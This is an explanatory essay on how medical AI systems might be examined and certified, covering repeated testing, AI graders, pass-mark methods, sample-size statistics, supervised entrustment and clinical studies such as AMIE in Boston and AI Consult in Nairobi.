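Suppose one system always gets the same 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong, while another has a 95% chance of getting each question right. A single run can't distinguish them, because both score about 95. Over five runs, the first system gets 95 questions right in every run, but the second gets only about 77 right in all five. The first is also much easier to make safe, because its maker can find the five weak topics and exclude them from its scope.

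Detecting rare, dangerous errors takes many more runs. If a system gives a harmful answer to a certain question one time in 20, examiners need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an error that occurs one time in 1,000, they need nearly 3,000. Runs are cheap for short questions. At the Vals AI prices for GPT-5 Mini, 59 runs of a 2,000-question exam would cost about $240. Setting the model's randomness to zero would make its answers more consistent, but the test is fair only if the company sells the product with the same setting.

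Someone also has to mark the answers. Fifty-nine runs of 2,000 questions produce 118,000 answers, and a physician who spent two minutes on each would work full-time for almost two years.

### Human and AI graders

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes the trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale in evaluating these systems, and treats evaluation by another model as a separate category from benchmarks and human evaluation. Short numerical answers need no judge, but for free text, examiners must choose between having doctors mark a few thousand replies and having software mark far more.

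The FDA's principles would apply to both. The examiner fixes the methods and pass criteria in advance, and either bases the marking scheme on clinical guidelines or has experts validate it. The graders are independent of the company selling the device and of the company that built the foundation model. Innolitics points out that the agency would expect the same independence when the grader is a language model, which implies that AI graders could be acceptable. A grader built on the same model as the device would be a poor choice because it could have the same weaknesses as the device.

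Innolitics, which builds such testing systems for clients, suggests that people mark 1,000 reports to train an AI grader, which then marks the other 9,000 in the set. In 2024 it proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the grader, expecting to accept more than 95% of its decisions, and that a second model also check the grader's work.

A 95% agreement rate can mean very little, however. If 50 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, a grader that passes every reply will agree with the doctors 95% of the time and miss all 50. Examiners need two figures instead: the share of dangerous replies the grader catches, and the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. They can then correct its count:

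true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of dangerous replies, wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and flags 685 replies out of 10,000. The true rate of dangerous replies is (0.0685 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 5%. About 500 replies are dangerous, and the grader has missed about 100 of them. This calculation gives a fair estimate of how often the device fails but can't identify the missed replies, so doctors would still have to read a sample of those the grader passed. They could also plant dangerous replies of their own, because a random sample will rarely contain enough of them to measure the catch rate well.

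Using several AI graders helps if they make different mistakes. Innolitics has used a majority vote of three graders on a benchmark of regulatory questions. If each of three graders is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to make independent errors, so the real gain will be smaller. The examiner should measure the panel's error rate against doctors' marks, as it would for a single grader.

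### Whether exams for doctors suit machines

Even a secret, well-marked exam may measure the wrong things. Sun and colleagues ask readers to imagine hiring a junior doctor called Alex Ivy, or "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent licensing scores. If Ivy were human, an employer could assume that a medical school graduate would notice when a request made no sense, give much the same advice from one day to the next, and usually know when to call a senior colleague. Licensing exams barely test these traits because nearly all human candidates have them, but an AI system can pass without them.

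Examiners could test the missing traits directly, as several of the FDA's elements do. Repeated runs test whether a system behaves consistently, and the calibration questions test whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Common sense is harder to test. An examiner might have a woman ask the agent to renew her husband's tablets and mention that his funeral was on Friday. Any doctor would question the request, and a doctor who did so would almost certainly notice other absurdities too, but a model may have learned to handle only this kind of question. Examiners also can't test for failures they haven't thought of.

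The other reply is to treat the exam purely as an entry filter. Systems that failed would be kept away from patients, and those that passed would only enter supervised practice, where doctors could observe the traits that the exam had missed. The exam would then have to measure much less, but it would be useful only if some systems failed it. Leading models pass licensing-style questions easily, so the USMLE stage in Bergman's design would probably exclude none of them. The harder safety questions would have to do the filtering, and the senior doctors supervising the next stage would have to spend time on whatever those questions missed.

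The two replies work best together. Examiners can use knowledge questions as a quick filter and should spend most of their effort on behaviour that nobody needs to test in a human.

### General-purpose models and diabetic eye disease

General-purpose AI models had done well on written exams, including one that prepares eye doctors for their boards. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested whether this general medical ability carries over to a particular task, reading photographs of the retina for blood vessel damage caused by diabetes. Purpose-built AI already does this screening without a doctor reading the image.

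The researchers used Messidor-2, a public set of 1,748 retinal photographs from 874 patient examinations. Three retina specialists had graded the images, and by majority vote 190 patients had more than mild disease. In February 2025, they gave the images to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-vision and Gemini-1.5-pro and asked for a true-or-false answer. They tried a minimal prompt, one that explained the grading scale, and one with five worked examples.

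The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. GPT-4o reached 0.83 at best, while GPT-4o-mini and Grok scored between 0.63 and 0.66. The researchers could not calculate an AUC for Gemini. They estimated an AUC of 0.94 for retina specialists.

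GPT-4o's plain answers missed many patients. The researchers therefore lowered the score at which an answer counted as positive, until they could be reasonably confident that the model would catch at least 80% of cases. With the prompt that explained the grading scale, the results were roughly as follows:

| GPT-4o | Patients with disease found, of 190 | False alarms, of 684 healthy or mild |
|---|---|---|
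| Plain answers | 108 (57%) | 89 (13%) |
| Lower threshold | 167 (88%) | 253 (37%) |

Neither version would be adequate. According to Hunt and colleagues, the FDA expects a system that makes this diagnosis alone to find at least 80% of patients with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it, even at the lower end of the margin of error. At the lower threshold, GPT-4o cleared only 63% of patients without the disease. The agency also requires a stricter reference standard, tied to how patients' disease is likely to progress, and results against it are usually 10–30% worse. Because the images are public, the models may have been trained on them.

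Changing the prompt also changed which patients GPT-4o missed. The overlap between the missed groups was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same patients every time. An examiner who used only one prompt would have had a poor idea of which patients the model was likely to miss.

All four models are now well out of date, so the study doesn't show how well current ones can read a retinal photograph. It does show that a model can do well on written questions about the eye and still read images of it badly. Hunt and colleagues point out that medicine takes the same risk with people, because nobody measures an eye doctor's accuracy on this task before granting a licence. In two studies, from 1993 and 2002, ophthalmologists found only 30–40% of cases when judged by the stricter standard, too few to pass as a medical device.

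Hunt and colleagues describe a possible alternative to device review. A developer would *bundle* a general-purpose model for one task by fixing its prompts, inputs, outputs and thresholds. The bundle would have to pass tests of general medical knowledge and also a rigorous test of the task itself, which doctors do not have to take. State medical boards could then license it to assist a physician, much as they license physician assistants, and the AI's creator would probably be liable for its errors. Hunt and colleagues call the idea speculative and do not endorse it outright. They worry that holding AI only to the standard of an average clinician would make care cheaper but not better.

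The task-specific test is the strongest part of the proposal, and it would have caught GPT-4o's weakness. But a model that helps with 200 clinical tasks would need 200 bundles, each with its own study. Hunt and colleagues say independent validation of the kind they want often costs tens of millions of dollars. Bundles make sense for a few high-risk tasks with clear answers, such as reading a scan, but examiners will have to rely on sampling for the rest.

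### Systems that outperform their graders

Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman, who study AI in medicine, have raised the problem of how to examine a system that is better than the people marking it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), their comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a table of studies in which leading models matched or beat clinicians at selected tasks in diagnosis and management. Most of the studies used simulated cases, so they don't establish that the models are safe with real patients, but they are enough to make this problem a practical concern.

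If the answer key is the consensus of a panel of doctors, the exam penalises any system that is right when the panel is wrong. Suppose the panel answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the system answers 95% correctly, with independent errors. The two will agree on 86% of the questions, so the system will score 86%. A system that had learned to copy the panel, including its mistakes, would score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time.

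Examiners can avoid this when later evidence settles the question. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, and years of follow-up show whose eyesight got worse, so a standard based on prognosis can expose errors that specialists share. For other questions, graders could read the system's reasons before finalizing the answer key and change it if the system had noticed something they missed. But a fluent argument for a wrong answer may also persuade them. Much everyday advice never proves clearly right or wrong. If a patient changes her tablets and feels well a year later, nobody knows how she would have felt on the old ones.

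## Setting the pass mark

Suppose the blood-pressure agent makes the right decision in 88% of its test cases. Whether that is good enough depends on who would otherwise make those decisions and how often they would be right. It also depends on how serious the mistakes in the other 12% are, because sending someone with a harmless cough to hospital is a much smaller mistake than missing a swollen airway.

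### The candidate standards

Bergman and colleagues would first compare an AI with exam candidates. Bergman told Penn LDI that it would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three USMLE steps and any relevant board exams. States require less of doctors. About nine in ten first-time candidates from US medical schools pass Step 1, and more pass the later steps, so most candidates below the median still get their licences. Fewer than half of candidates would meet Bergman's standard, because some who beat the median on one step fall below it on another. The USMLE programme would also have to supply unpublished data, because it has reported Step 1 results only as pass or fail since 2022. More seriously, the standard compares an AI with people taking an exam rather than with doctors treating patients.

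The FDA's discussion paper considers using practising clinicians as the benchmark instead. Digital Health Insights quotes two possibilities from it, "a median clinician in practice" and a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care. A panel would be harder to match than its typical member. If five doctors each decide correctly 86% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Real doctors share some of their mistakes, so a real panel would improve on its members by less.

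Panels also disagree more on some tasks than on others. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scored answers to five kinds of clinical task, and their agreement ranged from 67% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases to 95% on cases about managing patients. If each score were a pass or fail and physicians erred independently and equally often, 67% agreement would mean that each physician was right 79% of the time and a majority of three about 89% of the time. A flawless system would then score about 89% and miss a pass mark of 90%.

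The ALEC draft sets its benchmarks by "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The wording resembles negligence law, which sets a minimum standard of care rather than a typical one. A prudent doctor can be wrong without being negligent, so the phrase doesn't translate directly into an error rate. Reviewers could ask of each case whether a careful doctor might have done the same, but the state would still have to decide how many failures to allow. The draft also makes a strict limit difficult to adopt, because any benchmark that creates a material new barrier to market entry needs the votes of six of the nine board members and written findings that it addresses a substantiated risk to patients in the least restrictive way.

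A specialist is the natural comparison when the patient would otherwise have been referred to one. The FDA hasn't decided whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists, but says it might involve a clinician and the device working together, depending on the intended use. That would suit the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine. According to Medical Economics, both describe AI's proper role as supporting doctors.

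How well the doctor and agent perform together matters for autonomous products too. If a doctor using the agent makes better decisions than the agent alone, removing the doctor makes care worse, even if the agent beats doctors who work without it. But Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, expects human oversight to lower performance as models become more accurate, as Southwick reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). A certifier could test the doctor alone, the agent alone and both together to find out whether the doctor improves decisions on a particular task.

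Certifiers can also compare a system with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be an appointment next month, a web search or nothing. In a 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. The physicians may have been as good as the AI at choosing doses, but a patient has to reach a physician before a dose can change. A test that gave the AI and the physicians the same written cases would have missed this advantage. The comparison can also count against an AI, as in the Oxford study, where people with chatbots chose the right course of action no more often than people using their usual sources.

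### How the choice reverses a verdict

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the comparison matters for an agent that is right 88% of the time.

| Standard | Right decisions | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus panel | 95% | Fails |
| Hypertension specialist | 93% | Fails |
| Family doctor using the agent | 91% | Fails |
| Median family doctor | 86% | Passes |
| Least accurate doctor still considered prudent | 80% | Passes |
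| Care otherwise available | 65% | Passes |

In two older studies of diabetic eye screening, ophthalmologists found only 30–40% of patients with the disease, as judged by the strictest reference standard. A system that found 60% would do much better than those doctors but still fall well short of what the FDA expects of an autonomous system.

The conditions of a comparison can matter as much as the choice of clinician. Medical Economics reports that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. That is a fair way to compare unaided knowledge, but doctors with a difficult case normally look things up and ask colleagues, so the result doesn't show that patients would get four times as many correct diagnoses.

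Individual doctors differ as well. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a grader, using 411 marking criteria for cancer cases. The model did better than one physician, about as well as another and slightly worse than the physicians as a group. A company with those results could truthfully say that its grader had outperformed a doctor.

Examiners should decide what to compare a model with before they see any results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends writing the objective, endpoints and hypotheses into a protocol in advance. It also notes that a study may aim to show a minimum level of performance or to compare a model with a human. Those aims need different pass marks, and a company that can switch between them after seeing the results will usually find one that its model has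 met.

The most defensible default pass mark is the performance of the median clinician who does the task now, with the usual references and colleagues available. For a system that assists clinicians, the test should be whether that median clinician does better with it than without it. Where patients have no clinician, comparing the system with the care they would otherwise get is the right way to decide whether it would help, but a poor guide to how safe it should be.

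### How medical exams set pass marks

Examiners can set a pass mark relative to other candidates' scores, as with Bergman's median, or according to what a competent candidate should be able to do. With a relative mark, an AI could fail next year with the same answers that would have passed this year, if medical students prepared better and raised the median.

Licensing bodies generally prefer a standard based on competence, and many use the *Angoff method*, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark. Three doctors might rate four questions for the blood-pressure exam like this:

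| Question | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen lips and a hoarse voice on lisinopril | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Lisinopril taken with spironolactone | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Dose for poor kidney function | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| High reading caused by a decongestant | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The averages add up to 2.8 out of 4, so the pass mark is 70%. Real panels are larger and rate many more questions. They often discuss their estimates, look at how past candidates did and then rate the questions again, because experts tend to misjudge how hard a question is for a beginner.

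The panel can do this because its members have taught hundreds of new doctors and remember the weak ones. Nobody has comparable experience of a borderline AI. Examiners could still apply the doctors' pass mark to an AI, but the same score would mean something different. A doctor who scores 70% has probably missed the harder questions. An AI might answer the last three questions correctly but fail to send the woman with swollen lips to hospital, which would give it 75% and a pass.

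Another method, used in practical exams, suits conversations better because doctors would judge real transcripts instead of imagining what a barely competent machine might do. An examiner scores each performance against a checklist and also rates it overall as a clear pass, borderline or a clear fail. The pass mark is the average checklist score of the borderline performances. Doctors could mark 200 conversations between AI systems and simulated patients this way. If the borderline ones averaged 68 points out of 100, the pass mark would be 68.

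### Averages and separate minimums

A high total score can conceal dangerous errors, as the swollen-lips example shows. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, of which 100 test whether the system escalates emergencies. A system that misses 40 of those and answers everything else correctly scores 96%, but at that rate it would give the wrong advice to four in ten patients with an emergency.

Medical licensing partly avoids this by making candidates pass each step of the USMLE separately, so a high score in basic science can't make up for failing the step on patient care. Within a step, however, good answers on one topic can make up for bad ones on another. For AI, examiners should set a separate minimum for each ability that patients' safety depends on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants evaluations to identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't, and wants the risk criteria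 to account for both unnecessary and missed escalations, which implies at least two minimums for escalation, one for each kind of error.

Every extra minimum also gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck. If an adequate system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten sections, and the results are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Resits would give such systems another chance, but they would also help bad ones. A system with a 10% chance of passing on any attempt has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and a software company could submit a slightly altered version every week. Longer sections are a better solution because they reduce the role of luck. Examiners could also set separate minimums for only a few safety-critical abilities and judge the rest on their combined score.

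For the worst errors, such as doubling the dose of a dangerous drug, a certifier might want to fail any system that makes even one. How strict this rule is depends on the length of the test. A system that makes such an error once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. The certifier therefore needs to decide what error rate it will accept and work out how many cases would show that a system's rate is below that.

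### How many clean cases are enough

If a system makes serious errors at a rate *p*, its chance of making none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large *n*, the answer is close to

upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 250 cases without a serious error, an examiner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.2%. To show that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. A single error raises the bound by more than half:

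| Cases | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

If a company planned to show an error rate below 0.1% with 3,000 error-free cases but had one error, it would need about 4,740 cases in total, with no further errors.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle in use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Running 100 cases 30 times each gives 3,000 answers but only 100 cases, so it shows how consistent the system is but not how it would handle new cases. The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, 3,000 apparently clean cases count as about 2,400, and the bound rises to 0.125%.

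Examiners also have to count emergencies separately from other cases. If 2% of patients have an emergency, 3,000 ordinary patients include about 60 emergencies. Handling all 60 correctly shows that the system misses fewer than 5% of them. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the system would have to handle 300 emergencies correctly, which would take 15,000 ordinary patients. A simulated exam can include 300 emergencies by design, so this evidence is much easier to collect before the system is used on patients, provided that the simulated emergencies are realistic.

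### Showing that a system is no worse than clinicians

A comparison with clinicians requires a different calculation. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small study will often miss a large difference. If clinicians get 90 of 100 cases right and the system gets 84 of another 100, the difference is not significant by the usual test, but the results are compatible with the system being 15 percentage points worse.

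A *non-inferiority* test avoids this mistake. The examiner first chooses a margin, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable, and the system passes only if the results rule out anything worse. When both sides are truly right with probability *p*, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 comes from a one-sided 2.5% test, in which a system whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a system that is as good as clinicians an 80% chance of passing. If clinicians are right 90% of the time and the margin is three percentage points, each group needs about 1,570 cases. This assumes that the cases are independent and in two separate groups, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the system and clinicians are equally accurate.

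The number of cases needed depends heavily on these choices. A one-point margin would require about 14,100 in each group. More accurate systems would need fewer cases. With the three-point margin, a system whose true accuracy was 92% would need about 510 in each group. Giving both sides the same cases also reduces the number needed. If only one side is right in 10% of cases, and each side is right in half of those, about 870 shared cases are enough.

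The choice of margin should depend more on the risk to patients than on statistics. A three-point margin could mean three more wrong decisions in every 100, which might be acceptable for routine follow-up dates but not for chest pain. Certifiers should also compare each new system with clinicians rather than with the last system they approved. If clinicians were right 90% of the time, and the first system could be three points worse than them and each later system three points worse than the one before, the third could pass while being right only 81% of the time. The FDA's 510(k) process carries some of this risk because it compares new devices with older ones.

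These numbers are large for a start-up but small for a company whose chatbot has millions of users. The FDA acknowledges that some study designs it describes may be too small for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how to set sample sizes. Innolitics wants the agency to accept less certainty before a product is sold in return for monitoring afterwards. That might mean allowing a lower-risk product onto the market after 250 clean cases and collecting the rest while it is in use. Lenz notes that the FDA accepted this kind of exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

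### Whether machines should meet a higher bar

Many people feel that a machine should do better than a doctor before it treats anyone, since one fault in its software would repeat in every clinic that uses it. Suppose doctors and an AI each mishandle 1% of a million patients. The doctors' 10,000 errors are scattered, but the AI's might all affect people who take lithium, which some blood-pressure drugs can raise to dangerous levels in the blood. The AI could then fail every patient in that group and still have a 99% success rate.

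Repetition also makes faults easier to find and correct. A fault that affects every patient on lithium leaves a clearer pattern than thousands of unrelated slips, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once, whereas changing the habits of 10,000 doctors takes years. Repetition justifies separate minimums for groups of patients who might share a fault. It doesn't alone justify demanding a lower average error rate, because the AI's total harm in this example is no greater than the doctors'.

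The scale at which an AI is used also justifies demanding more evidence. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That would mean up to 24 serious errors a year for a doctor who sees 2,000 patients, and up to 12,000 for a system that sees a million. A licensing board overestimates some doctors and underestimates others, so its mistakes partly cancel out across the profession. If a certifier overestimates a widely used AI, the mistake applies to all of that AI's patients.

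One solution is to raise the limit on patient numbers as evidence accumulates. If a certifier would accept at most ten serious errors before its next review, an upper bound of 1.2% on the serious error rate allows about 830 patients, and a bound of 0.1% allows 10,000. The ALEC draft would let a state cap patient numbers in this way while a licence is provisional.

The main objection to a higher bar is that it harms people who have no doctor. In a hypothetical county, 10,000 people with high blood pressure have nobody to treat it, and 5% of them come to serious harm each year. An AI would reduce that to 2% and a doctor to 1.5%. If the AI must match the doctor before anyone can use it, 300 more people come to harm for each year of waiting. The rule might push the developer to reach 1.5% after a six-month delay. If so, 150 more people would come to harm during the delay and 50 fewer in each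 later year, so the rule would take another three years to prevent as much harm as the delay caused.

The argument is strong for that county but much weaker for a neighbouring county where people already have doctors. Replacing those doctors with the 2% system would harm 50 more people in every 10,000 each year. A lower pass mark for places without doctors therefore makes sense only if the certificate restricts the system to those places. The minimum for recognising emergencies should not be lower there, because a patient with no doctor has nobody else to notice what the system misses.

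The ALEC draft would lift limits on location and patient numbers for people who can't see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. But to qualify, they need a referral or attestation from a licensed physician, which someone without a doctor may struggle to get. The exemption also covers people with severe or multiple chronic conditions, wherever they live. These patients may need care most, but a wrong dose is more likely to harm them than a healthier patient, and the draft would let them use the system before its provisional period ends.

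## Supervised practice before independence

A system that passes the examination has still never treated a patient. Doctors get that experience in residency. The FDA's nearest equivalent is *clinical confirmation*, a set of five kinds of study that a company could use after benchmarking and before sale. Supervisors use residency to decide how much a doctor may do alone, whereas a company would use clinical confirmation to show that its product works in realistic conditions.

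### Withdrawing supervision task by task

In medical education, *entrustment* is the decision to let a trainee do a task with less supervision. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed making this decision separately for each *entrustable professional activity*, a piece of work such as admitting a patient with pneumonia. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) presents these activities as the step between showing competence and deciding how closely to supervise someone. Supervisors consider skill, but also whether the trainee reports honestly what they did and asks for help in time. A resident who admits skipping part of an examination may earn more trust than one who never seems to make a mistake.

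The usual scale runs from watching to working alone, and it translates fairly easily to the blood-pressure agent:

| Supervision | Resident | Blood-pressure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Watches a senior doctor do the task | Records what it would do, but staff can't see it |
| Direct | Acts with the supervisor in the room | Drafts each prescription for a clinician to approve |
| Indirect | Acts with a supervisor on call | Sends prescriptions, and a clinician reviews them all the same day |
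| Independent | Acts alone | Acts alone, and clinicians check a sample |

The agent could be at a different level for each task. It might renew tablet prescriptions for stable patients, subject to same-day review, draft dose changes for a doctor to approve, and only record what it would do for patients with kidney disease. Utah's prescribing pilots also loosen review in phases.

Some companies already supervise chatbots at one fixed level. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That delay is fine for advice about a rash but could be too long for a patient whose airway is swelling.

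Entrustment suits software less well in other ways. Supervision trains a resident as well as assessing them, but a model usually doesn't learn from a doctor's corrections until its maker retrains it, and the retrained model is a different system with no track record. Supervisors also generalise from the cases they see. A resident who handles pneumonia well and calls for help early will probably be sensible about asthma too, but a model's abilities may be too uneven for that inference.

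### Studies that leave patients' care unchanged

Innolitics lists the FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. The least demanding is *retrospective evaluation*. A company might give the blood-pressure agent last year's messages from a clinic's patients, then compare its decisions with what the doctors did and what happened next. The FDA would allow synthetic cases as a supplement where real data are thin. Real messages have misspellings, missing facts and several problems at once, which are rare in exam cases. The only risk to patients is a loss of privacy. But the records contain answers only to the questions the doctors asked, and if the agent would have chosen a different drug, nobody can know how the patient would have done on it.

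The choice of cases can also make a system look better than it is. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study that compared AI with physicians in virtual urgent care. The researchers chose simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and left out incomplete records. Even so, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. Declining a case may be safe, but somebody else must then see the patient, so a certifier should report how often a system declines as well as how often it is right.

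In *shadow deployment*, the system runs on live cases and the company records its outputs, but clinicians don't see them. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as blood results that arrive after the system has made its decision. The clinicians' decisions also give an unbiased comparison, because the outputs can't influence them. The method works well for software that reads scans or records, but poorly for a chatbot. A hidden chatbot can't question the patient and has to rely on the clinician's questions, so the test doesn't show whether it would have asked good ones itself.

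Shadow deployment doesn't change anyone's care, but it creates an ethical problem because the hidden output may contain a correct warning that the clinician has missed. Someone outside the care team should therefore check urgent outputs as they appear and have the authority to pass on a warning, even though this spoils the comparison for that patient.

*Standardised patients* are trained actors whom a chatbot can question freely. They can also describe a heart attack without being in danger, so examiners can include as many emergencies as they like. Several studies have tested Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE this way. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 primary care physicians across 100 scenarios, each spanning several visits. Specialists judged the results without knowing which were AMIE's, and found its reasoning about management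 non-inferior to the physicians'. AMIE's recommendations were also more precise.

In most of this work, AMIE and the physicians communicated with the actors by text, which puts doctors at a disadvantage because few of them hold whole consultations that way. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes later work on sound and video. A limitation that is harder to overcome is that an actor has learned one coherent story, whereas real patients may be frightened, type badly, or have booked the appointment for something other than what worries them.

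### Clinician adjudication and prospective studies

The two most rigorous forms use real patients. In *clinician adjudication*, qualified clinicians judge the system's outputs on real cases, with or without knowing where each output came from. This is useful for questions with no single right answer, such as how to manage back pain. The risk depends on whether anyone acts on an output before the adjudicators have judged it. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could supply the adjudicators.

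A *prospective study* follows patients from the time the system becomes involved in their care. It is the only one of the five that can show whether patients recover sooner or are harmed less often, especially if researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to use the system or not. It also exposes patients to the system's mistakes. The FDA would not require one for every device, which is reasonable for a tool that drafts appointment reminders but hard to justify for an agent that prescribes.

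### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and was told to stop it if anyone was in danger, AMIE distressed the patient, its advice might cause harm, or the patient asked to stop. The clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

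One hundred patients completed a conversation, and 98 of them attended their appointment. The supervisors stopped none of the conversations, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a true stop rate of 3%. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added remarks on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

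The patients were also at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded people with known pregnancies, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AMIE recognises an emergency. Two people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had given when booking, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A study using actors might not have shown this mismatch.

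AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers hid from both patient and clinician. This part of the study resembled a shadow deployment followed by clinician adjudication. The researchers put AMIE's and the clinicians' plans into the same format, and panels of three physicians rated them without being told which was which. When raters guessed the source, they were right 59% of the time, not clearly better than chance.

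The ratings showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) similarly reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. These figures may be too high, because AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. Most clinicians who answered the survey had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The comparison of management plans has a similar flaw, because the clinicians had AMIE's notes and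 could also examine the patient.

Two details of the study matter as much for certification as its results. After 50 conversations the system had become slow, so the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and the change was acceptable in a feasibility study, but a certifier would have had only about 50 conversations with each model. The eight physicians who rated the conversations and plans are among the study's authors, so they were not the independent adjudicators the FDA has in mind.

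One physician watched each conversation, which probably used more doctors' time than it saved. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. Google has since begun a nationwide randomised study with the virtual care company Included Health, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

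### AI Consult in Nairobi

The strongest evidence about patients' health comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The language model GPT-4o checks a clinical officer's notes as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the officer should reconsider. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

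Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
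|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it.

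Documented care improved more clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would find the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji concludes from decades of quality improvement in hospitals that doing better on measurable steps of care does not necessarily make patients healthier. A supervised stage that graded only an agent's notes and decisions could therefore show improvement without patients getting healthier.

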